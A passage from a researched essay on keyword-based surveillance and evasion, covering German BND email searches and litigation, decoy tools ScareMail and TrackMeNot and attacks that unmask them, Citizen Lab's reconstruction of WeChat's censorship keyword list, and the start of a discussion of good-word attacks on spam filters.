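The lawyer wanted to prove that the BND had searched for everyday words, and suggested *Atom*, *Bombe* and *Schleusung* (smuggling) as examples. The government had given the court a copy of the BND's 2010 application for terrorism searches with the search terms blacked out. The lawyer asked the judges to obtain the full applications for all three areas, but they refused. In May 2014 they dismissed the suit as inadmissible without ruling on whether the searches were lawful.

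Under German procedure, a person who asks a court to declare a government measure unlawful has to show that it affected them. The lawyer did not dispute the government's statement that none of the 213 relevant items was the lawyer's. The BND might still have copied some of the lawyer's emails, searched them and deleted them as irrelevant, but the court found that the lawyer had shown only that this was possible. The court noted that the BND could tap only certain routes and at most 20% of their capacity, and the deputy chair of the G 10 Commission confirmed at the hearing that the real share was much lower.

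The search terms made no difference to this reasoning because, in the court's view, the intrusion on privacy happens when the cable operator copies the traffic to the BND, before the BND searches it. Even proof that the BND had searched for *Bombe*, and that the lawyer had used the word in emails, would not have shown that any of those emails travelled through a cable the BND was tapping. The judges left it to the G 10 Commission, which meets in secret, to check that search terms are selective enough.

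The BND's logs might have shown whether it had captured the lawyer's emails, but the law required the BND to delete its logs at the end of the year after it created them. Logs from 2010 had to be deleted by the end of 2011. The panel published the 2010 figures on 10 February 2012, so most of the evidence was gone before the public knew about the flood. The lawyer sued in February 2013, after the deadline for deleting any logs from 2011 had also passed. The court declined to hold the missing evidence against the government because the BND had only followed the law.

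This deletion deadline came up again ten years later in a different case. In 2015 parliament had given the BND a further power to search international traffic for signs of cyberattacks, and several people had challenged it in 2016. In October 2024 the Federal Constitutional Court held that strategic surveillance is in principle compatible with the constitution if the rules are proportionate, but that the rules for cyberattack searches were not. It allowed those searches to continue for the time being under three conditions:

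- The BND must remove domestic communications automatically as far as is technically possible, and immediately delete any that get through.
- It may not use search terms that concern the core of private life, even for people abroad.
- It must keep its logs if they may matter for notifying people or for a later court case.

The last condition addresses the kind of problem the lawyer had faced, but the rule the court borrowed for it makes an exception for the initial review. The condition might therefore not protect the records of emails that staff discard at that stage, when they would have discarded any of the lawyer's emails.

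The court gave parliament until 31 December 2026 to pass new rules. Without them, the power to search for cyberattacks lapses on that date, but the powers to search for terrorism, proliferation and smuggling remain because the order did not strike them down. Judging by past results, the BND would probably lose little from a lapse. heise online's *Ruling*, a news report on the decision, notes that the BND had 130 search terms for cyberattacks in the first half of 2019 and judged none of the resulting matches relevant. According to the panel, the BND ended these searches in March 2019. It ran none in 2021 or 2022.

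### From millions of matches to hundreds

In 2021 the BND collected 691 communications with its search terms, down from 37 million in 2010. It used 1,098 terms in the first half of the year and 1,329 in the second, and wrote 59 reports on the results, of which 45 were on proliferation, ten on smuggling and four on terrorism. That is about one report for every 12 communications, whereas in 2010 one item in 175,000 was relevant. The two measures differ slightly because a report could draw on several communications, but that can't account for the gap.

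The panel did not explain the fall, and neither fewer search terms nor less spam can account for it alone. The number of terms fell to about a twelfth of its earlier level. If each remaining term had produced as many matches as the average term did in 2010, there would have been about three million matches. Even if nine tenths of those were spam and all of it disappeared, about 300,000 would remain, more than 400 times the actual number.

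Something else must also have changed. The BND may have replaced common words with phone numbers, addresses and rare product names, tapped much less traffic, or started removing spam before counting matches. Much more email was also encrypted in transit by 2021, and a word search on a cable can't find terms in encrypted text. The size of the drop gives some support to the lawyer's suspicion that the choice of terms mattered in 2010. If the BND could later search for the same dangers with so few matches, the earlier flood may have been more avoidable than the panel suggested. But the evidence is indirect, and nobody outside the system knows what the BND missed in 2021 by searching more narrowly.

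The published figures have since become less detailed. For 2022, the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium's *Bericht über die Durchführung des Gesetzes zur Beschränkung* (2024) gives only totals: 2,726 search terms over the two halves of the year, 543 communications and 22 reports. It no longer divides them among terrorism, proliferation and smuggling. Left party members of parliament asked the government for the missing breakdown of search terms for 2022 and 2023, and for the number of communications the BND had judged relevant in those years.

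On 30 June 2026, the government refused to provide the figures, even as classified information. The Bundesregierung's *Informationsumfang im Berichtswesen zu Eingriffen der Nachrichtendienste in die Grundrechte* (2026) argued that such numbers could reveal how the intelligence services work and divide their attention, and that people under surveillance could then change how they communicate. The government confirmed that the oversight panel still receives the number of relevant communications every six months.

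There is a reasonable case for keeping the search terms secret, since anyone who knew them could avoid them or put them in decoys. The case for hiding counts is weaker. The panel published that the BND had 579 search terms for smuggling in the second half of 2021, and it's hard to see how a smuggler would benefit from knowing that. Without the number of relevant communications, outsiders can no longer calculate precision, which is how the lawyer and the public learned in 2012 that there was a problem.

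### The hacked Yahoo account

In 2011, the NSA discovered that spam could defeat searches for addresses as well as searches for words. Address searches should return fewer irrelevant messages, because a stranger's email about gardening can contain the word *Bombe* but is unlikely to contain a particular suspect's address.

The account comes from NSA slides titled "Content Acquisition Optimization", which the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked. Barton Gellman and Ashkan Soltani reported on them in the Washington Post in October 2013, in an article about the agency's collection of email address books as they crossed the internet. On one representative day, the NSA collected more than 440,000 from Yahoo alone. The system in the incident picked out traffic by address, so it could match somebody else's inbox or address book if it contained a target's address.

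In autumn 2011, an unknown person hacked the Yahoo account of an Iranian target and used it to send spam. The target's contacts included several Yahoo groups, some with hundreds or thousands of members, so each message reached many people who had no connection to the target. Repeated mailings multiplied the matches, and so did email software that automatically added contacts to other people's address books. The volume of data Australia's signals intelligence agency was collecting for the NSA rose steeply. After nine days, the NSA stopped collecting the address books of the target and several contacts, a step its staff called emergency detasking.

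The spam matched because of the address it came from, regardless of its wording. A filter that looked for words such as *bomb* would have ignored an advertisement for watches or pills. An address is a good selector only while it is rare in other people's traffic, and the hacker had made this one common. The NSA could not fix the problem by choosing a more specific term, because an email address is already about as specific as a search term can be.

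The two agencies also handled the spam differently. The BND kept searching, and its staff or software had to discard millions of useless matches. The NSA reduced the load by giving up part of its collection on a person it had targeted. Nobody has disclosed whether the NSA missed anything important as a result. NSA staff used the incident to argue that the agency should collect more selectively and store what analysts needed, instead of taking in everything and sorting it afterwards.

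Neither flood of spam seems to have been intended to disrupt surveillance. The spammers whose emails matched the BND's terms presumably wanted customers, and there is no public evidence that the Yahoo hacker knew the NSA was watching the account. The BND still received tens of millions of emails, more than the millions that Jam Echelon Day's organisers had hoped for.

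## ScareMail and TrackMeNot: programs that generate decoy text

In 2013 the artist Ben Grosser released ScareMail, a program meant to clutter surveillance as spam had done by accident. It adds a story full of suspicious words to every email its user writes in Gmail. Nobody outside the NSA knows whether ScareMail has ever affected a search. There is better evidence about TrackMeNot, a browser extension that surrounds people's web searches with decoys, because researchers have tried to separate the decoys from the real searches and have often succeeded.

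### How ScareMail writes a story

Many of the Jam Echelon Day emails were easy to recognise because they contained the same published lists. ScareMail writes something closer to prose. Grosser (2013), in *ScareMail*, describes the process:

1. A language-processing program finds every noun and verb in Ray Bradbury's novel *Fahrenheit 451*.
2. It replaces them with "scary" words in the matching grammatical form.
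3. The browser extension builds a new text from the altered novel with a Markov chain, which picks each word at random from those that followed the preceding word or words in its source.
4. The extension adds the result to the signature of the email, where the user can edit it.

In *Want to get the NSA's attention?*, Patrick Howell O'Neill quoted a typical result: "Phished, do you find these Taliban looking about clouds? I poison so, yes."

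The NSA has not released a list of its search words, so Grosser borrowed one that the Department of Homeland Security used to search social media. It contains *Al Qaeda*, but also everyday words such as *plot*, *facility*, *wave* and *dock*.

Grosser made every story different so that the NSA could not filter them out by looking for a fixed block of text. This improved on the 1999 lists, but the stories still share vocabulary, short runs of words that the Markov chain copies from its source, and sometimes the names of Bradbury's characters Montag and Clarisse. The NSA's n-gram method, which compares texts by runs of letters, might well have grouped the stories together. Grosser also published the source code, so anyone could generate thousands of samples and train a filter on them.

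### Words and intent

Grosser mainly argues that "words do not equal intent". The BND's 2010 results support this, since almost none of its matches were relevant. He also argues that searching for *plot* would be fruitless if every email contained the word. That is true, but the effect depends on how many people install the program and how common the word already is.

Suppose that one email in 10,000 carries a ScareMail story, and that every story contains both *plot* and *Al Qaeda*. If 1% of ordinary emails already contain *plot*, the stories add only about 1% to the matches for that word. But if one ordinary email in 100,000 mentions *Al Qaeda*, the stories multiply the matches for that name by eleven. The decoys would disrupt searches for rare terms most. They would add the least noise to searches for the multipurpose words on Grosser's list, which best illustrate his point about intent.

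Grosser told The Daily Illini, a student newspaper, that ScareMail was "first and foremost a work of art" and that its effects were speculative. Roy Campbell, a computer science professor who directed a security research centre, told the paper that surveillance would continue regardless.

### What US selectors may contain

Grosser wrote that the NSA searches email for predetermined keywords, which it calls selectors, and he named the NSA programs PRISM and XKeyscore as targets. Official accounts of PRISM contradict this description. PRISM operates under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad and compel US companies to help.

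The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal agency that reviewed Section 702 in 2014, reported that a selector must be a specific address or number that the target uses. Selectors "may not be key words (such as 'bomb' or 'attack')", or even a target's name. Rachel Brand (2016), a member of the board, repeated the rule in Senate testimony. At least one critic of the programme, the lawyer Jennifer Granick, accepted it too. emptywheel's *David Medine's PCLOB Defense* (2014) accused the board's chairman of labouring the point in a reply to her after she had already conceded it.

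In PRISM collection, the FBI sends a selector, such as an email address, to an internet company on the NSA's behalf, and the company hands over messages to or from that address. Adding a ScareMail story to an email does not change whether the company hands it over, because the selection depends on the addresses and not on the words in the message.

The NSA also collects messages as they cross the internet's main cables, and until 2017 it collected some that merely mentioned a target's address. PCLOB explained that a message could match if it contained the address "JohnTarget@example.com", but not if it contained only the name "John Target". ScareMail's list of scary words would not have triggered this search, because a decoy needed to contain a real target's address.

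Keywords can matter later, when analysts search messages that the government already holds. Nextgov's *Intel agencies doubled use of US person-tied search terms* (2025) notes that search terms tied to Americans can include names, which cannot be used as selectors. The NSA's 2011 rules for handling Section 702 data also allowed searches by keyword or phrase if they were reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence. A ScareMail story could clutter the results of such a search, but only if the email had entered the database for another reason.

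XKeyscore, a system for searching intercepted internet traffic, fits Grosser's description better. The Guardian reported on it in July 2013, using a 2008 NSA presentation leaked by Edward Snowden. The slides distinguished "strong" selection, for example by email address, from "soft" selection by content. Analysts could search by keyword or language, among other things, and the system held about three days of unfiltered traffic. Section 702's ban on keywords does not settle what the NSA may do with XKeyscore. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, explains that Section 702 generally covers collection inside the United States or from US companies, while a separate presidential order covers collection overseas.

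A ScareMail story that crossed a tapped foreign cable without encryption could therefore have matched a keyword search. The public does not know which words the analysts used, how often they searched by words alone, or whether anyone filtered the stories out. An analyst who combined a keyword with a particular country and language would have seen few of the stories. When ScareMail came out, Nextgov's *How to Get NSA's Attention (It's Art)* raised the basic objection that gaming a filter requires knowing how it works.

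### Decoy searches

TrackMeNot is aimed at search engines instead. In 2006 AOL published three months of searches by about 650,000 people. It had removed their names, but their searches were enough to identify some of them. Daniel Howe, an artist and programmer, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum released TrackMeNot that August, and Howe and Nissenbaum (2008) counted more than 350,000 downloads. The extension pads the user's search history with made-up queries so that a search engine cannot easily build a profile of the user's interests.

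The first version of TrackMeNot was crude. In a 2006 post titled *TrackMeNot*, security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that it combined random pairs of words from a list of 1,673 and sent one pair exactly every twelve seconds. He also objected that padding does not hide a search that is incriminating by itself. If the government wants to know who searched for "al Qaeda recruitment centers", ten thousand other searches will not help. No later version of TrackMeNot could fix this, because under the any-match rule a single match is enough.

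Later versions of TrackMeNot addressed the crude word list and the timing. They took their first queries from news feeds and lists of popular searches, then gradually replaced them with phrases from the search results. They could send a burst of decoys after a real search, and they clicked on some of the results while avoiding advertisements.

### Separating real searches from decoys

In 2010, Peddinti and Saxena tested one of these versions in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*. They chose 60 people from the AOL data, including light and heavy users, and replayed each person's last month of searches while TrackMeNot ran. The first two months served as the history a search engine would already have. They trained standard classifiers on this history and on 42,334 decoys from a separate copy of TrackMeNot, treating each query as a bag of words.

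On average, the classifiers identified 48.88% of the real searches and mistook only 0.02% of the decoys for real ones. The share of real searches they identified ranged from under 10% for some people to 100% for others. The average is somewhat inflated because it uses the best result from three classifiers. A fourth, Naive Bayes, averaged about 21% across the same 60 people.

Ten of the 60 people raise the average considerably, and without them it falls to about 39%. Five of the ten searched only at weekends and five divided their searches between weekdays and weekends. The best classifier found almost every real search in both groups. Peddinti and Saxena explained the weekend result by saying that any weekday query had to be a decoy, but they had left dates out of the main test, so the classifiers could not have used that clue.

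The researchers also concluded that sending more decoys might not help. For one person, logistic regression identified 56.25% of the real searches whether TrackMeNot sent ten decoys an hour or ten a minute. This conclusion overlooks that with more decoys, even a small error rate can produce many false matches. At ten a minute, a browser running for 30 days sends 432,000 decoys. The classifier labeled 0.06% of decoys as real at that rate, which would be about 260. If the person made 100 real searches that month, the classifier would identify about 56 of them, so only about 18% of the searches it labeled as real would be real. At ten an hour, it labeled no decoys as real.

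*SimAttack* (2016) found this pattern in a larger test. It used 100 very active AOL users and added 14,880 decoys for each, at a rate of 60 an hour for eight hours a day. The attack scores a new query by its overlap with each of the user's past queries. For two queries with word sets *A* and *B*, the overlap is

*D* = 2 × |*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

where |*A*| is the number of words in *A*, and *A* ∩ *B* contains the words they share. "Cheap flights Boston" and "Boston flights tomorrow" share two words out of three each, so *D* is 4/6, or 0.67. The attack then combines the overlaps, giving the most weight to the closest past queries, and labels the new query real if the result passes a threshold. If the attacker knows which news feeds supply the decoys, the program can generate its own decoys and check whether the new query looks more like them or like the user's history.

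*SimAttack* found the same share of real searches regardless of the number of decoys, but more decoys lowered its precision. With one decoy an hour, almost every query the attack labelled real was real. With 60, precision was 87.1% if the attacker knew the feeds and 62.4% otherwise.

An attacker may not need the user's history. In *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all*, Al-Rfou, Jannen and Patwardhan (2012) ran the extension with three people and grouped all the queries by meaning, then labelled the largest group as real. They measured similarity in meaning by how often words occur in similar contexts on Wikipedia. The method worked on small samples because people tend to make several searches on one subject, while TrackMeNot chose each decoy at random. It failed over several days because the decoys came to include several queries from the same news sources, which also formed groups.

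| Test | What the attacker had | Real searches found | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peddinti and Saxena, 60 people | User's history and sample decoys | 48.88% | not reported |
| Al-Rfou and colleagues, 79 queries | No history | 14.7% | 100% |
| Al-Rfou and colleagues, 600 queries | No history | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| *SimAttack*, 100 people | User's history | 36.8% | 62.4% |
| *SimAttack*, 100 people | User's history and the news feeds | 45.3% | 87.1% |

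### What gave the decoys away

The classifiers identified real searches far better from their words than from their timing. When Peddinti and Saxena gave them only the words of each query, the classifiers found between 82% and 93% of the real searches by two test users. With only the dates and times, they found at most 14%. Adding the dates and times to the words usually made the results worse.

The classifier also had to be trained on the user's own search history. When Peddinti and Saxena trained it on someone else's, it found none of the real searches. People tend to repeat their searches, and this repetition distinguished their queries from decoys drawn from headlines. TrackMeNot should therefore protect a new interest better than an old one, at least against this kind of attack.

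Both large tests may have made the decoys too easy to spot. The real searches came from 2006 AOL data, but the decoys came from later news, including 2014 headlines in the case of *SimAttack*. The decoys could therefore mention people and events that nobody was searching for in 2006. Peddinti and Saxena argued that the gap did not matter because they ignored the times of the searches, but ignoring the times does not remove the difference in words. *SimAttack* did check the words and found that 85.6% of those in its decoys also appeared in the AOL data, which leaves about one in seven that did not.

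None of these tests used decoys written by a language model, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with a current one. Such a model could easily write grammatical decoys and stay on one subject for several searches, which would remove the clue that Al-Rfou and colleagues used. The anonymous Cypherpunk who wanted indistinguishable decoys in 1999 doubted that software could write them, but writing them is no longer the main obstacle.

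Matching the user's history is harder. If someone often searches for diabetes, decoys about gardening will still stand out. Decoys about diabetes would hide the individual searches but strengthen the impression that the person is interested in it. Peddinti and Saxena noted the same limit in TrackMeNot. A language model could instead generate searches based on a second, invented set of interests for months, but a search engine with older records could identify which interests came first. The search engine could also use its own language model to look for the decoys.

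### A weapon of the weak

Nissenbaum and the media scholar Finn Brunton have defended this kind of noise, which they call obfuscation. In *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, they argue that a person who avoids data collection may have to give up credit, insurance and much of ordinary commerce. People therefore hand over data on terms they did not choose and cannot change.

Brunton and Nissenbaum, in *Obfuscation*, draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who judged a society partly by how its rules treat the worst off. They count people under surveillance as worse off in power and knowledge, and conclude that these people should be free to obfuscate, within ethical limits, even if this somewhat disadvantages the powerful. Nissenbaum calls obfuscation a "weapon of the weak", a phrase from James C. Scott's work on how Malaysian peasants resisted authority when they could not rebel.

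The argument depends on whether people have a better option. Ethan Zuckerman, who works on technology and civic life, described a talk at MIT where Nissenbaum pointed to the collapse of Do Not Track, an effort to let people opt out of tracking, and said that new laws could take years. Zuckerman suggested supporting companies that promise not to use people's data, such as the search engine DuckDuckGo. He shared her pessimism about regulation but doubted that a tenured professor is weak in Scott's sense.

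Privacy advocates who agreed with TrackMeNot's aims still criticised it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation called it "wholly ineffective at serving its stated purpose". Schneier recommended Tor, a network that hides where a query comes from. Nissenbaum replied that the tools do different jobs, since TrackMeNot hides a person's interests, not their identity. *SimAttack* partly supports her. With an anonymity service alone, the attack linked 36.7% of queries to the right person among 100 users. Adding decoys reduced this to 20.5% when the attacker did not know the news feeds, but only to 35.4% when the attacker did.

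Another defence of noise is that it can be worthwhile as a protest. Brunton and Nissenbaum see value even in a "mere gesture" of refusal, and Houssiau and colleagues report in *Web Privacy* that some developers of these tools describe their goal as protest against mass data collection more than robust privacy. That is fair to users who understand this goal. But the TrackMeNot website also says that the extension "hides users' actual search trails", and somebody who believes this may search less carefully. *The search engine deceiver* (2025) reports that the extension has not been updated since November 2019 and warns that unmaintained extensions are themselves a security risk.

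The objection that TrackMeNot wastes resources has weakened. Schneier calculated that a query every twelve seconds came to 2,400 in an eight-hour day, or about 60 megabytes of traffic. The later default of ten an hour comes to 80. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that Tor uses many times more traffic per query than a direct search.

Decoys can also draw suspicion to the people who send them. TrackMeNot's first word list could produce searches such as "mailbombing bibles", and Schneier doubted that these would make anyone's real searches less noteworthy. The developers answered that users could choose their own news feeds, but many people never change the default settings. ScareMail adds suspicious words deliberately, and they also reach the inboxes of friends who did not choose to take part. Grosser did not expect the NSA to act against his users, and said that if it did, "we've got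 large problems".

The most serious objection to decoys is that they could cause an agency to miss a real threat, and it applies much more to ScareMail than to TrackMeNot. TrackMeNot, if it works, leaves a search engine with a less accurate profile for selling advertisements. But if ScareMail worked as Grosser described, analysts with limited time would find fewer of the messages that matter, and the victims of a missed attack could be anyone, including the people Brunton and Nissenbaum want to protect. Nissenbaum responds to security arguments by saying that databases built to prevent terrorism also put people at risk, and that there may be greater goods than safety from terrorism. That is a reason to limit what agencies collect, but a weaker reason to make their searches fail at random. In practice, ScareMail has probably done little such harm, because it cannot affect collection by address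 and few keyword searches would have returned its stories.

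## WeChat: a keyword filter measured from outside

Nobody outside the NSA could check whether ScareMail's stories matched the agency's searches. A censor's word list is harder to hide, because blocked messages don't arrive. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has used this to reconstruct part of the list used by WeChat, China's most popular messaging service, with over a billion monthly users.

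WeChat's owner, Tencent, runs the filter on its servers, which check each message on its way to the recipient. The filter applies to accounts opened with a mainland Chinese phone number, even if the user later switches to a foreign one. According to Citizen Lab's *WeChat Surveillance Explained* (2020), neither the sender nor the recipient learns that WeChat has blocked a message. China holds companies liable for what their users post but gives them no central list of banned words, so each company must decide what to block.

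Each entry on WeChat's list is a combination of one or more terms. The filter blocks a message only if every term in a combination appears in it, in any order and any distance apart.

### Cutting an article down to the blocked words

Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion* (2020), by Lotus Ruan, Jeffrey Knockel and Masashi Crete-Nishihata, looked for combinations related to the coronavirus. The researchers used three test accounts, one with a mainland Chinese number and two with Canadian numbers, and never contacted real users. The test had four steps:

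1. A program collected articles from the front pages of news sites in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan.
2. One Canadian account sent the text of an article to a group chat containing all three accounts. The other Canadian account did nothing, and was there because a group needs at least three members.
3. If the Chinese account did not receive the text, the researchers concluded that it contained at least one blocked combination.
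4. They then sent shorter and shorter versions until they had the fewest characters that WeChat would still block.

Identifying which keywords triggered the filter is difficult when a keyword is repeated. If Wuhan is one of the triggering keywords and appears twice in an article, deleting either mention leaves the article blocked, so a test that deletes one passage at a time can wrongly suggest that neither matters. Xiong and Knockel (2019), in *An Efficient Method to Determine which Combination of Keywords Triggered Automatic Filtering*, found flaws in the procedure that earlier studies had used. According to Lantern, a collection of findings from censorship research, that procedure gave wrong results in 44% of test cases, so some older lists of WeChat's banned terms are probably unreliable.

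Xiong and Knockel's replacement deletes text from the front of the article. If WeChat blocks an article with *Xi Jinping* near the beginning and *epidemic spread* near the end, the program first sends only the second half, which gets through because the name is missing. It then tries the last three quarters, and keeps halving the range where the name could start until it finds the first character. It adds characters one at a time to find where the name ends, then searches the rest of the article for the next term. It stops when the terms it has found are enough on their own to get a message blocked. This takes about 35 messages per article, compared with 343 for the old procedure. The reduction matters because Tencent has made test accounts harder to register.

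### The coronavirus list

Between 1 January and 15 February 2020, the researchers found 516 blocked keyword combinations about the coronavirus, 132 in January and another 384 in the first half of February. WeChat was probably blocking more in February, but the tests also had more chances to find blocked combinations because there was more news about the virus.

| Subject | Combinations |
| --- | --- |
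| National leaders | 192 |
| Government bodies and policies | 138 |
| Hong Kong, Taiwan and Macau | 99 |
| Speculation and unconfirmed claims | 38 |
| Factual information about the disease | 23 |
| Li Wenliang, a doctor punished for an early warning | 19 |
| Petitions and collective action | 7 |

Many of these combinations catch harmless messages. Only 39% of the ones about government bodies and policies were critical. Another 51 referred neutrally to policies that the authorities had confirmed or that media available in mainland China had reported, such as the lockdown of Wuhan. One came from a Foreign Ministry spokesperson's briefing. WeChat also blocked *US Centers for Disease Control* together with *coronavirus*, and a combination of *Wuhan*, *virus*, *happens* and *people-to-people transmission*. Together, the 51 neutral combinations and the 23 factual ones make up 14% of the total,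 not counting many neutral references to national leaders.

The 14% is a share of keyword combinations, not of messages. One broad combination could block more messages than a hundred narrow ones, and Citizen Lab could not see how often real users triggered each one. The sample also contained more articles from state media than from other sources, which may be why so few combinations were critical.

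It is also unclear how many of these were mistakes from Tencent's point of view. A rule that blocks the premier's name alongside *pneumonia*, *Wuhan* and *Beijing* stops many messages that aren't critical. That is a mistake if the company wanted to stop only criticism, but not if officials wanted less talk of any kind about leaders and the outbreak. The researchers considered both explanations and suggested that companies may block too much because the penalties are for blocking too little.

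### What a second term achieves

YY, a Chinese live-streaming service, blocked any message that contained a keyword on its list. It stored the list inside its app, where the researchers could read all of it. On 31 December 2019, a day after Li and other doctors raised the alarm, YY added 45 terms about the outbreak. Six weeks later it removed five of them, including *pneumonia patient* and *virus infected*. The five averaged 4.3 characters, compared with 5.9 for those that stayed. The researchers suspected that the shorter terms had blocked too much ordinary conversation.

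WeChat can block a common term only when it appears with other terms. Techdirt's *China's Precision Censorship Machine Allows Some Controversial Keywords* (2017) quotes an example from an earlier Citizen Lab study of a crackdown on human rights lawyers. *Mainland China*, *Wang Quanzhang's wife* and *harassment on relatives* each got through alone, but WeChat blocked a message that contained all three. In ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship*, a censorship worker similarly said that *concentration camp* became sensitive only in combination with *Xinjiang*.

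The following numbers are invented to illustrate how much this can help. Suppose that 100 messages in a million accuse officials of covering up an epidemic. Each contains *epidemic* or *cover-up*, and 80 contain both. Among the harmless messages, 20,000 contain *epidemic* and 1,000 contain *cover-up*. If the two words are unrelated in harmless messages, about 20 harmless messages will contain both by chance. Related words occur together more often, so the last row assumes that a tenth of the harmless messages with *cover-up* also contain *epidemic*.

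| Rule | Accusations blocked | Harmless messages blocked | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either word | 100 | about 21,000 | 0.5% |
| Both words, if unrelated | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Both words, if related | 80 | 100 | 44% |

The second term removes more than 99% of the false positives, but the filter then misses 20 accusations that use only one of the words. The gain is smaller for long texts. A news article can contain both words in unrelated paragraphs, and WeChat's filter ignores the distance between them. False positives also add up over a long list. If 516 combinations each blocked 20 different harmless messages in every million, together they would block about 10,000.

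### Why padding fails

A rule that requires several terms together is still an any-match rule, so padding cannot unblock a message. In the coronavirus study, WeChat blocked whole news reports because of a few words scattered through them. For *We Chat, They Watch* (2020), Citizen Lab made a document that named Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, between two lines of filler text, and added 64 random characters. WeChat blocked that too. Padding can also cause a block, because the added text may supply the missing term of another combination.

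Decoys wouldn't achieve much either, because WeChat blocks these messages automatically and has no reviewers to exhaust.

Users have therefore changed the sensitive words or put text into pictures. Some replaced the first character of the Chinese for *coronavirus* with one that sounds the same, making it "virus of officialdom". Others called Xi Jinping "someone" or "emperor". Tencent responded to each of these tactics. The coronavirus list included the officialdom pun, and WeChat reads the text in images and compares the images with ones it has already banned.

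Allusion is the hardest of these for a word list to handle, because it uses ordinary words. WeChat blocked messages containing both *someone* and *himself*, a reference to Xi's claim to be personally directing the response. Many messages about other people must contain both words. Each time users adopt an everyday word as a code, the censor has to choose between letting the code through and blocking unrelated messages that use the same word.

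Although added text generally cannot unblock a message, it could unblock some emails on QQMail, Tencent's email service. Knockel and Ruan (2021), in *Measuring QQMail’s automated email censorship in China*, found 173 blocked keyword combinations and 43 others that could switch off particular blocking rules. Each rule had its own set of zero to 38 exceptions, so general padding would not have worked unless it happened to include an exception to the rule the email had triggered.

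The researchers couldn't explain why the exceptions existed. Some were as politically sensitive as the terms they unblocked. One theory was that a spam check sometimes cut the censorship check short, but that would not explain why different rules had different exceptions. The exceptions also raise a small doubt about the WeChat results, because shortening a message can remove an exception and activate a second rule, leaving the tester with a combination that includes unnecessary terms. If WeChat had similar exceptions in 2020, some of the 516 combinations may be longer than the real ones.

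### Files from accounts outside China

WeChat does not apply its political filter to conversations between accounts registered with foreign phone numbers. Citizen Lab found that WeChat still analysed the files these accounts sent and used the results to block files in China.

Besides its word list, WeChat kept a list of fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file's contents. WeChat delivered a new sensitive document the first time somebody sent it to a Chinese account, then examined it, stored its fingerprint and blocked later copies. If WeChat blocked a document the first time anyone sent it to a Chinese account, it must already have examined that document somewhere else.

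In November and December 2019, the researchers sent three new documents, on three different days, to a group of only Canadian accounts. They then sent each one to a group with a Chinese account, and WeChat blocked all three. It had not immediately blocked any of the more than 100 new documents they sent straight to a Chinese account. The contrast was smaller for images, because WeChat could recognise some new images immediately. It blocked 49 of 60 images sent straight to a Chinese account, and all 60 that were first sent to the Canadian group. A difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

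In a further experiment, which didn't rely on statistics, the researchers made 20 pairs of images, each containing a sensitive image and a harmless one with the same fingerprint. After they sent the sensitive images between Canadian accounts, WeChat blocked all 20 harmless ones in China. When they sent harmless images from other such pairs without first sending the sensitive ones, WeChat blocked none. The experiment also showed that outsiders could make the filter block harmless images.

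The tests covered documents and images, not chat text, and they did not show whether Tencent gave anything to the Chinese government. Tencent's data protection office never answered the researchers' letter of January 2020 or their reminder. After the findings came out in May, the company said all content shared among international users was private, according to Inquirer's *WeChat content outside China used for censorship* (2020). The statement doesn't explain how a picture sent between Canadian accounts could cause another picture to be blocked in China.

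### Language models and word lists

Chinese platforms have since added tools that do more than match words. WeChat, the microblogging site Weibo and the video app Douyin all use AI to scan text, photos and video, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). In *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) found that AI now does much of the online censorship in China, and that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell their censorship systems to smaller companies. From more than 100 job advertisements for censors, they also found that companies still need people to make political and cultural judgements.

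The most detailed evidence about the use of language models for censorship is a leaked database. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* describes 133,000 texts meant for a model that flags sensitive content. They include a complaint about rural poverty and a plea for help against police who were extorting money from business owners. A person could write either without using a banned term, so a word list would miss them unless it also blocked much everyday speech. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) adds that the database contained instructions for sorting and ranking the texts. The database's origin is unknown, and nothing connects it to WeChat in particular. Xiao's *Leaked files reveal China is using AI to erase history of Tiananmen* (2025) describes a separate leak of hundreds of pages of classified documents about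 the censorship of the 1989 massacre.

The Carnegie Endowment describes what scholars call the "authoritarian data problem", in which the more a state suppresses dissent, the fewer examples of it exist for training a model. Files from users abroad, who can write more freely, could supply some of the missing examples. But Citizen Lab's experiments showed only that WeChat added such files to a blocklist, not that Tencent trained a language model on them.

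Platforms still use keyword lists alongside the models. ChinaFile reports that they generally automate censorship with these lists, and either remove a matching post or send it to a person. Chinese companies that offer AI chatbots and similar services must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, and 611 such services had registered with the authorities by November 2025. Ryan and colleagues note that a national standard also tells these companies to reject any source of training data if more than 5% of it is illegal or undesirable, a limit that applies to the average across a source instead of to single messages.

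Nobody seems to have published a test of how WeChat now divides filtering between its word list and its models. Citizen Lab's method of cutting an article in half would be harder to apply to a model. It works on a word list because a listed combination stays blocked whatever surrounds it, but a model that classifies the whole text might block an article and pass both halves. Padding could become useful again against such a model, because it changes the context. If a platform blocks everything that either system flags, padding might get a complaint about rural poverty through, but not a message that contains a listed combination.

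## Spam filters and the good word attack

A spam filter can rarely be as strict as WeChat's, because legitimate mail uses most of the same words as spam. Many spam filters instead give each message a weighted score based on its words, with weights learned from examples of spam and legitimate mail. A spammer can lower the score by padding a message with words common in legitimate mail, a tactic researchers call the good word attack.

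### How naive Bayes scores an email

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, described naive Bayes as the most popular spam filter of the time. It starts with emails that people have labelled as spam or legitimate, and records what share of each group contains each word. For a new email, Bayes' theorem gives the odds that it is spam:

P(spam | words) / P(legitimate | words) = [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] × [P(words | spam) / P(words | legitimate)]

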